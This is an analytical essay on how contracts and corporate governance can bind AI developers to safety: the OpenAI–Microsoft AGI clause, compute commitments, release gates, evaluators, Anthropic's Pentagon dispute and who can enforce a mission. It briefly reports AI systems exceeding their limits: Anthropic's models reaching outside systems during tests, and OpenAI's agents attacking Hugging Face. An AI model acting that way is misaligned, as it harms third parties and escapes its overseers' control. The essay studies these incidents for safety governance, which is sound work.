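When OpenAI accepted Microsoft's first billion dollars, it announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, but an unlimited licence might have let one company's shareholders profit from AGI and decide how to use it. The AGI clause let OpenAI license its earlier technology to pay for research while keeping AGI under its nonprofit's control. Nobody could foresee what AGI would do, so the clause left OpenAI with what Grossman and Hart call the residual control rights over it.

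The clause was hard to apply because nobody could say when AGI had arrived. The 2019 contract defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. But AI improves at some tasks long before others, and the definition doesn't specify which jobs count or how to measure performance in them.

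A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test set a number, but the parties would still have had to forecast what a system could earn. It also had little to do with danger, because Microsoft would have kept its rights to a model that could help someone build a weapon but couldn't earn much.

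The second difficulty was that OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain from the answer. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune (2025)), and Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to base one on an AI coding agent. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes a cut-off following an AGI declaration as the only risk to Microsoft's access to the technology. Yet a board that sincerely wanted to protect the public would have had to antagonise Microsoft when OpenAI needed it as its largest investor and main computing supplier, so the clause was probably more useful for bargaining than for safety.

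In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel would check any declaration of AGI. Their announcements didn't name the panel's members or explain how it would decide. The panel's decision now mattered much less to the mission, because Microsoft's licence covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration could end Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research rights, but not its access to the models. OpenAI had therefore given up the clause's main protection six months before the clause ended.

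The April 2026 terms made the revenue share "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Foley both read as ending the clause. Microsoft gained payments and a licence that no declaration could end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gained a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell through Amazon and Google. Neither company's statement offers the public a replacement for the protection the clause had promised.

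### Revenue share

A revenue share lets a customer or investor profit from the developer's success without owning the developer. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, although neither company has confirmed the figure. The Information put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's share would be nearly $1.2 billion for that quarter, or nearly $4.8 billion a year at that rate.

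The April agreement capped OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft. The Information reported the cap as $38 billion, though Reuters could not verify this (The Standard). At $4.8 billion a year, OpenAI would pay $24 billion from 2026 to 2030, and it would reach the cap only if its revenue over that period totalled $190 billion. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion, which would require about $675 billion in revenue by the end of 2030.

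The payment comes out of revenue, so it takes a larger share of profit than its rate suggests. If a developer spends 70 cents to earn a dollar, a 20 per cent revenue share takes two-thirds of the remaining 30 cents. The developer would lose money on any product with a margin below 20 per cent. This discourages it from selling products cheaply and gives it a strong reason to find a way out of the contract, such as declaring AGI.

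The cap can also reduce how much a delay costs the recipient. Suppose OpenAI holds back a model that would earn $500 million a month. Without a cap, Microsoft permanently loses $100 million for each month of delay, because the payments stop in 2030. If OpenAI will reach the cap anyway, Microsoft gets the same total slightly later. A revenue share with a cap and no early end date therefore gives the recipient less reason to object to a delay, though Microsoft would still lose something as a shareholder and as a seller of computing.

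### Computing purchases

Computing suppliers want long commitments because they have to build data centres before they can sell the capacity. A take-or-pay commitment obliges the developer to pay for a fixed amount of computing even if it uses less. This protects the supplier against a fall in demand and gives the developer a reliable supply, usually at a lower price.

In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Where's Your Ed At reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026. It cites a Bloomberg estimate that this was about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI sales. Foley reports that OpenAI also accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.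 A supplier that depends this much on one developer will want that developer to keep growing.

If the hypothetical developer signs a take-or-pay commitment for $300 million of computing a year, a three-month pause in training would leave it paying $75 million for computing it doesn't use. The contract should let the developer use that computing for safety tests or carry it into the following year. The supplier could also resell the idle capacity and credit the proceeds to the developer. If resale recovered half the price, the pause would cost the developer $37.5 million.

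The supplier may also ask for a right of first refusal, which lets it match any competitor's offer. The developer still gets the best price offered, but other suppliers won't spend much time preparing offers that they expect someone else to match. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to the $250 billion purchase.

### Information and audit rights

The product company needs to know whether its money pays for its own models. It could ask for a monthly record of the computing each project uses and interview the research leaders every quarter. The developer needs information in return, particularly about faults that appear once customers use a model.

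These rights become dangerous when the two companies compete. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business* reports that Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in 2024, while Microsoft was still OpenAI's largest investor. The FTC staff worried that a cloud company could get information from its partner that no other competitor could get. An independent auditor can reduce this danger by examining the developer's records and reporting only whether the developer kept its promises.

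The contract should also specify when each side must notify the other. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and a customer can't rely on being told informally when even a board wasn't. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review some releases, but most commercial contracts have no such body. For the invented company, 60 days' notice of each planned release and 48 hours' notice of a serious fault would be a sensible start.

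### Change of control

A change-of-control clause protects each company if the other gets a new owner. The product company would want to end the contract if a competitor bought the developer, and the developer might not want its models to pass to whoever bought the product company. The clause should cover a sale of the main assets as well as the shares. Even then, a competitor could hire most of the developer's researchers without triggering it.

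Some investors ask for a veto instead. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over OpenAI's "Major Decisions", including mergers and restructurings. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent. Microsoft had no board seat or votes, but it helped bring Altman back after the board fired him in November 2023.

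Microsoft's veto proved valuable in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and it had to finish by the end of the year to secure funding from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. The two companies settled on a 32.5 per cent stake for Microsoft, which fell to about 27 per cent after new investors came in.

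An investor's veto can protect a mission if the investor shares it, but it can also let the investor demand payment for its consent. The invented product company should have the right to end the contract after a takeover of the developer, but not to forbid the takeover. It could then protect its products without gaining control over how the developer raises money.

### Termination and what each side keeps

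The product company's right to leave replaces much of the protection it gives up by paying fixed fees. Lerner and Malmendier's 2010 study of biotechnology agreements explains how such a right can work when the customer can see that researchers are neglecting its project but can't prove it in court. When the customer leaves, it takes rights even to work the researchers did for themselves with its money, so researchers who divert the money risk losing what they made with it.

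The termination payment has to be large enough to protect an honest developer but small enough that the product company can still profitably leave a dishonest one. Suppose that after two years of honest work, continuing the contract is worth $100 million to the company, after the remaining fees. Ending it and taking the unfinished research is worth $140 million before the termination payment, because the company's own staff could finish the work more cheaply. If the developer has diverted the money, continuing is worth only $20 million and ending is worth $120 million. The payment must therefore be above $40 million, the company's gain from leaving an honest developer, and below $100 million, its gain from leaving a dishonest one.

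A safety delay can look like dishonesty to a customer that cares only about money. Suppose a delay reduces the customer's value from continuing the contract to $50 million but leaves the research worth $140 million. If the customer can terminate by paying $70 million, it gains $20 million by leaving and taking the delayed model. A termination payment of $95 million would make staying more profitable. But if a longer delay reduced the value of continuing to $10 million, the payment would have to exceed $130 million to keep the customer, and leaving a dishonest developer would then never be worthwhile.

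No single payment can handle both cases, so the contract should limit what the product company can take when it leaves. It could leave at any time, but it could not take a model that the safety committee was holding back, or the research needed to recreate that model. The independent auditor would check that the developer had spent the money on the held model, to stop it from diverting the money and claiming that it was holding the model back for safety.

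| How the contract ends | What the product company keeps | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| It expires | A licence to delivered models for two years | Ownership of all models and research |
| The product company leaves early and pays $95 million | Delivered models and the unfinished research it paid for | Earlier research and work paid for by others |
| The product company leaves while the committee is holding a model | Delivered models only | The held model and the research behind it |
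| The product company stops paying | Delivered models for six months, if it pays for them | Everything else |

The two-year licence gives the product company time to find another supplier without shutting down its products. Microsoft has similar protection, since its licence runs two years beyond OpenAI's last revenue-share payment. The developer has less time to find new income, because without other customers, the $95 million termination payment and its $125 million reserve would cover its computing and other costs for just over five months.

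## Writing safety duties into the contract

The invented contract lets the developer's safety committee hold back a model without the developer losing its fee, and stops the product company from taking that model if the company leaves the contract. It does not yet require either company to do anything for safety. Both need safety duties, because the product company will have its own copies of the delivered models and will decide who uses them.

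A general promise to develop and deploy AI responsibly would be almost useless, since each company could decide what that required. More specific promises can be just as useless, as the table shows.

| Duty | Vague wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | "The companies will review major models for safety" | Which models are major, and whether a bad review stops the release |
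| Outside evaluation | "The developer will consult independent experts" | Who picks them and what they can see |
| Incident reporting | "Prompt notice of serious incidents" | What is serious, and when the clock starts |
| Security of weights | "Industry-standard security" | Which standard, and who checks |
| Limits on use | "The customer will use the models responsibly" | Who decides a disputed case |
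| Right to pause | "The developer may take reasonable safety measures" | Whether delivery dates move and the fee continues |
| Subcontractors | "Each company will choose its contractors with care" | Who pays when a well-chosen contractor makes a mistake |

### Release gates

A release gate is a test or approval that a model must pass before the developer hands it over or anyone deploys it. Approval from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was one such gate. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without their knowledge, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the account, which comes from a *New Yorker* investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

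Microsoft told the *New York Times* in 2024 that its tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to a Windows Central article reproduced on windowscentral.pages.dev. But the allegations also included a claim that Sam Altman failed to tell others about the test, so the lawyer may not have been denying that the test took place.

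The review requirement failed because Microsoft already had both the model and a search engine to put it in, and the board could review only what someone submitted to it.

A usable gate should therefore cover early versions of a model and count any use by people outside the two companies as a release, even a small trial in one country. It also needs a minimum testing period. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. The invented developer must give 60 days' notice of each planned release, and its committee should have the finished model for at least 30 of those days.

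The reviewers also need the power to block a release. OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as assessing risks and making recommendations to the company's leaders, who can presumably reject them. At the invented developer, two of the three committee members can place a hold on a model, and the contract should bar the product company from releasing it until the hold ends.

An exception for competition would also weaken the contract. OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that provision. In a contract, such an exception would let the least careful competitor set the standard. The invented developer's committee already has to consider competitors' releases when it explains a delay, but a competitor's release should not automatically end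 the delay.

Finally, the product company should not have the weights before the committee has finished. The company's 20 remaining researchers can run their own tests on the developer's systems. For the first two years, however, the developer will be using the product company's machines, so the developer should encrypt unreleased models and keep the keys. That makes a quiet early release difficult, but people who run the machines may still be able to access a model while it is in use.

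The contract also needs to make launching a model without approval unprofitable. If the product company expected to earn $50 million by launching early, it might consider a $10 million payment worth making. The contract should instead require the company to hand over everything the model earned before approval.

### Outside evaluators

A committee that gets all its information from the developer's staff may never hear about a problem. Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, and they may know things that the developer's researchers don't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, outside experts helped the company test the model in high-risk areas that require specialist knowledge. But if evaluators report only to the developer, they can do little about a danger they find.

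In September 2026, Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who come from an outside organisation but work within the developer. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming its commitment.

Embedded evaluators could examine a model during training, before the company has announced a launch date and come under pressure to meet it. But evaluators who work beside the researchers for a year may come to think like them. Replacing some evaluators each year would help, though new ones would need time to learn how the developer works.

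The companies made both promises in public statements, which they can revise. A customer with a contract could insist on access. In the invented case, the trustees would choose the evaluators and pay them from the trustees' $5 million technical budget. The evaluators would have access to every model for at least 30 days, including a version without its safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. They would report to the safety committee and the product company's safety staff at the same time, and the developer could not remove them for reaching conclusions it disliked.

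### Incidents and stolen weights

The two companies have already agreed to tell each other about serious faults within 48 hours, but they still need to decide when that period starts. If it starts when a company confirms a fault, an investigation could last three weeks before anyone has to report anything. It should start when an employee first has good reason to suspect a fault. The contract should also list the events that must be reported, such as an injury, a model acting outside its permitted systems, or the loss of model weights.

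A developer will be slow to report faults if a report can cost it money. Suppose the product company could withhold a quarter's fee after any serious incident. Reporting one would then cost the developer $125 million, and a manager who was only half sure of a fault would be tempted to keep looking for an innocent explanation. The contract should let the product company claim for the damage a fault causes, but should not penalise the developer for reporting it.

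Reporting alone won't stop a fault from doing harm. The separation left the developer unable to withdraw a model that the product company already had, but the development contract can let the developer require the product company to switch off an affected function within 24 hours and keep it off for up to 14 days. Researchers from both companies would use that time to decide whether the danger was real. The shutdown has a time limit because a developer could otherwise use it against its customer in a dispute over money.

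The security clause has to bind both companies, since a thief will go to whichever one guards its copy of the model weights less carefully. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus of hackers working for foreign states, people who get jobs under false identities, and outsiders who put pressure on employees. A firewall does little to stop the last two. A usable clause would name the controls, limit how many people at each company can reach the weights, and require an annual break-in test by an outside firm. If one company failed the test, the other could stop sending it new models until it fixed the weakness.

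NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights. A one-month delay would waste $25 million of the hypothetical developer's computing, so the contract should treat a pause for security like any other safety pause.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Limits on use are probably the hardest of these duties to agree on, because they restrict what the customer can do with something it has paid for. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) began with two such limits. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

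Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept that term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

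The government did much more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record justifying these actions "slim". In March, the department ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in work for the department.

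Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that it does not apply to a company enforcing its contract in good faith.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The judges held, two to one, that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. They also rejected its free-speech claim. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract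 term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

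The dispute's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The company gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it noted Amodei's public statement that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected. According to an excerpt on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), it also cited his remark to employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app had reached second place in the app store. The whole Pentagon contract was worth less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, whereas the invented developer would be defending its limits against its only customer.

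### Whether a supplier should restrict a government

The government bases its case on authority and reliability. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

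Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what its product will do. According to the appeals court, Claude had already refused tasks that government users gave it, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation.

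On the other side, a rule that allows every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and legislatures have written little law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise of safe products if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

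Much of the disagreement disappears if refusing to buy from a company is treated as separate from punishing it. Both sides accept that the department may drop Claude and find a supplier with fewer restrictions. The reliability argument is a good reason to do that, or to make a supplier disclose every restriction before it signs. It is a much weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude in the department's work. Anthropic's position was weakest over the overseas operation, because a commander can plan around a disclosed refusal but not around a dispute over what the contract means.

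The hypothetical contract should therefore name the forbidden uses and list the tasks that the developer has trained each model to refuse. If the companies disagree about a use, an independent expert should decide within ten days. The product company should stop that use in the meantime, unless stopping would endanger someone.

The limits must also apply to customers who buy through another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 by selling Claude through their cloud accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud company bills these customers, so the developer may know little about them. The hypothetical product company would have to put the same limits into its customers' contracts and let the auditor check that it enforces them.

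If the product company has defence customers, a designation like Anthropic's could force it to remove the developer's models from that work. The contract should let the company use another supplier's model for that work. Otherwise, it would have to choose between its defence customers and the developer, and would probably press the developer to drop the limits.

### What a pause costs

Most contracts excuse a supplier for events outside its control, such as a flood. A safety pause is the developer's own choice, so a court would probably treat delivering a model late as a breach unless the contract allowed the pause.

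The hypothetical contract should let the safety committee pause training as well as delivery. Every delivery date would then move later by the length of the pause, and the fee would continue as the payment terms provide. The developer would have to explain the pause in writing within five days and keep supporting the models it had already delivered. The auditor, who already checks spending on held models, would confirm that the paused project had stopped.

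The contract with the computing supplier matters just as much, because its take-or-pay commitment would require the developer to pay $75 million for three idle months, in addition to any fee it lost.

Anthropic's commitments are far larger. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owed about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years and could not cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is $11 billion to $16 billion a quarter. The table compares this with two of Anthropic's contracts. The table assumes that the paused developer has no other use for the computing power and, for SpaceX, that the developer gives notice on the first day.

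| Commitment | Three-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Invented developer: $300 million a year | $75 million | $300 million |
| Anthropic and Amazon: at least $110 billion over ten years | $2.75 billion | $11 billion |
| Anthropic and SpaceX: $1.25 billion a month, with a 90-day exit | $3.75 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Anthropic's cloud agreements together: about $450 billion | $11 billion to $16 billion | $45 billion to $64 billion |

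The SpaceX terms come from InterCapital, an investment firm. The exit clause makes a long pause much cheaper, but SpaceX can use it too, so Anthropic could lose the computing capacity on three months' notice.

Under the Amazon contract, by contrast, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised by April 2036, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If the $110 billion is a single ten-year total, Anthropic could make up for a three-month pause by using more computing later, and the pause might cost it nothing. The invented developer should also ask for a multi-year total, because a pause is much easier to reconcile with a promise to spend $1.5 billion over five years than with a promise to spend $300 million every year.

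Other estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different agreements. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its future cloud purchases at at least $475 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone total $276.2 billion, which Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity.

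The actual payments will also be uneven. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that part of Anthropic's committed spending falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion due within a year, which includes leases, averages about $17.5 billion a quarter.

Anthropic could sell some of this computing capacity to customers during a pause in training. It runs its computing as one shared pool, and customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so selling some of that capacity might increase its earnings for a few months. The greater cost would come later, if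 competitors released better models. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the average cloud bill for two to three years without revenue. The invented developer has only its $125 million reserve and no customers waiting for spare capacity, so it depends much more on the wording of its contracts.

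### Answering for subcontractors

Developers hire other companies to test their models, and those companies make mistakes. In 2026, during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic attributed this to an error that left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions had ruled that out. NDTV reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected and that its prospectus does not name the partner.

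The partner may have made the error, but Anthropic had supplied the models and agreed to the tests. The owners of the systems had no contract with either company. In Britain and the United States, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it can be if, for instance, it chose the contractor carelessly or the work was unusually dangerous. An injured outsider could therefore spend years finding out who is liable.

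The development contract can set how the developer and the product company divide a loss, though it can't settle an outsider's rights. Suppose the developer pays a testing firm $2 million a year, the firm's liability is capped at that amount, and a mistake by the firm causes $30 million of damage. If the developer is liable only for its own staff's mistakes, the other $28 million falls on the victims or the product company. The contract should instead make the developer liable for its subcontractors' mistakes as if they were its own, and the developer would then recover what it could from the firm. If the firm had to accept liability up to $20 million and carry insurance for that amount, the developer would have to pay the remaining $10 million.

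This also gives the developer a reason to choose a careful firm instead of a cheap one. The product company should accept the same responsibility for its resellers and for anyone who stores the weights on its behalf.

Outside evaluators complicate the rule because the developer would be responsible for people whom the trustees chose and whom it can't dismiss for their conclusions. The developer may therefore try to control their work. The contract can prevent this by dividing the responsibilities. The developer runs the machines and must check that they are isolated before each test, while the evaluators decide what to test and what to report. If a model gets out because a machine was connected to the internet, the developer pays, even if the evaluators designed the test.

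## Who can enforce the mission

The hypothetical product company and its developer can each sue the other for breaking a safety duty, but they can also agree to ignore it. If the product company badly wanted a model that the safety committee was withholding, and the developer badly wanted its contract renewed, neither would sue. Someone else would then have to enforce the duty, and would need a legal right to sue, evidence of the breach, and a remedy that a judge could order in time.

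### Suing a public benefit corporation

The public cannot sue a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for neglecting its public benefit, which in Anthropic's case is the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by Claude could still sue the company under ordinary law, but only over the injury.

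Shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit against its mission if they together hold 2 per cent of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. Anthropic's listing made such a suit much easier to start, because about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price would meet the $2 million threshold. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need 2 per cent, which would be worth $25 billion at its November 2026 valuation. Few investors own that much, and those who do are unlikely to complain that the company cares too much about profit.

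Anthropic's trust may not qualify to sue either. It holds a single Class T share, which is far less than 2 per cent of the company and probably has no market value. If the directors neglected the mission, the trust could replace the ones it elected, but it might have to find a shareholder willing to sue.

A shareholder who does qualify to sue has a lot to prove, because the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest under this rule, so Dario and Daniela Amodei could each vote on a release with about $20 billion at stake.

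The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the rule in July 2026, in the case mentioned earlier about the sale of a public benefit corporation. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and accepted money from two existing lenders, whose combined stake could rise from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, but they conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better offer. The judge dismissed the case but left open whether courts should examine more closely how directors balance the different interests when control of a company changes hands.

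The ruling protects directors from investors who want more profit, but the same rule would also protect those who chose profit over safety. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A board that always did this would be very hard to challenge, whatever it decided.

Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest does not act in bad faith by failing to balance the three interests. Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for honest carelessness, so shareholders who win a lawsuit would more likely get an order changing a decision than money. The invented developer's charter could treat a deliberate failure to balance as bad faith, but that might make good directors harder to recruit.

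Shareholders also need to know what the company is doing. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give them a statement of its objectives, the standards its directors chose for measuring progress, the facts about that progress and its own assessment of it. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, but a charter can require both, and the invented developer's charter should.

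Finally, shareholders can vote to give up public benefit corporation status. Until 2020, Delaware required approval from two-thirds of the shares. Now the board proposes the change and a majority of the shares entitled to vote must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. xAI gave up its status in 2024. The invented charter should require the trustees' consent to give up the status, as it does for a change to the trust's powers.

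### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the law leaves most of its supervision to state attorneys general. OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from California and Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, both states agreed not to object to the new plan in return for promises from OpenAI.

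Some of these describe powers that the OpenAI Foundation already had or was about to receive, such as choosing the company's directors and stopping a release through its safety committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds several others:

- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most kinds of new shares that can vote on directors.
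- The chair of the safety committee stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- Within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's existing directors must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

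California's attorney general can take a dispute over these promises to the San Francisco Superior Court. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a proposed change. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year, so he gets information that no shareholder or donor could easily demand. He cannot veto a change, but he would have 21 days to persuade a judge to stop it. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, but it sets no penalty for a broken promise.

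Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She also gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance. Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, so humanity has no such representative there.

The promises have gaps. The Foundation's power to approve changes lasts only while it holds its special shares, which its board may decide to give up. OpenAI also promised to publish its Charter, which includes a clause saying it would stop competing with a safety-conscious competitor and help it instead, but a court could much more easily order OpenAI to publish that clause than to act on it.

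California may also hesitate to enforce the agreement. The memorandum's first promise is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. An elected attorney general would have to consider those jobs before asking a judge to block something OpenAI badly wanted.

### The first year

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, as another separate director on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document marking the agreement's first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board.

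That criticism is fair, although removing the company's directors has become slightly easier. It now takes six of the Foundation's 11 votes. If Christiano and Zico Kolter both supported removal, they would need four of the nine shared directors to join them. Previously, Kolter alone would have needed four of seven.

The campaigners also complain that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years and removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement. They object to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Sam Altman and two other OpenAI directors or executives hold shares. Most of these complaints would be hard to turn into a court case. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team, and the mission it protects is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Cerebras contract might breach the promise of robust conflict-of-interest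 policies, but that depends on who approved it and what they knew.

The report card overstates the agreement when it says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly. The memorandum has no such term. It requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if they disagree, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. The committee can therefore probably get help if it asks, but nobody has promised that it will ask.

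OpenAI's defence rests partly on the text of the agreement, in which the attorneys general accepted overlapping boards and asked for yearly training in the directors' separate duties. OpenAI can also point out that, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it published a technical report on the attack, disclosed other incidents and asked California's governor for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners answer that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary. California's attorney general is investigating the attack, but no court seems to have ruled on the undertakings yet.

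### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later sued to enforce its founding purpose. He accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by diverting money given for a public purpose. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

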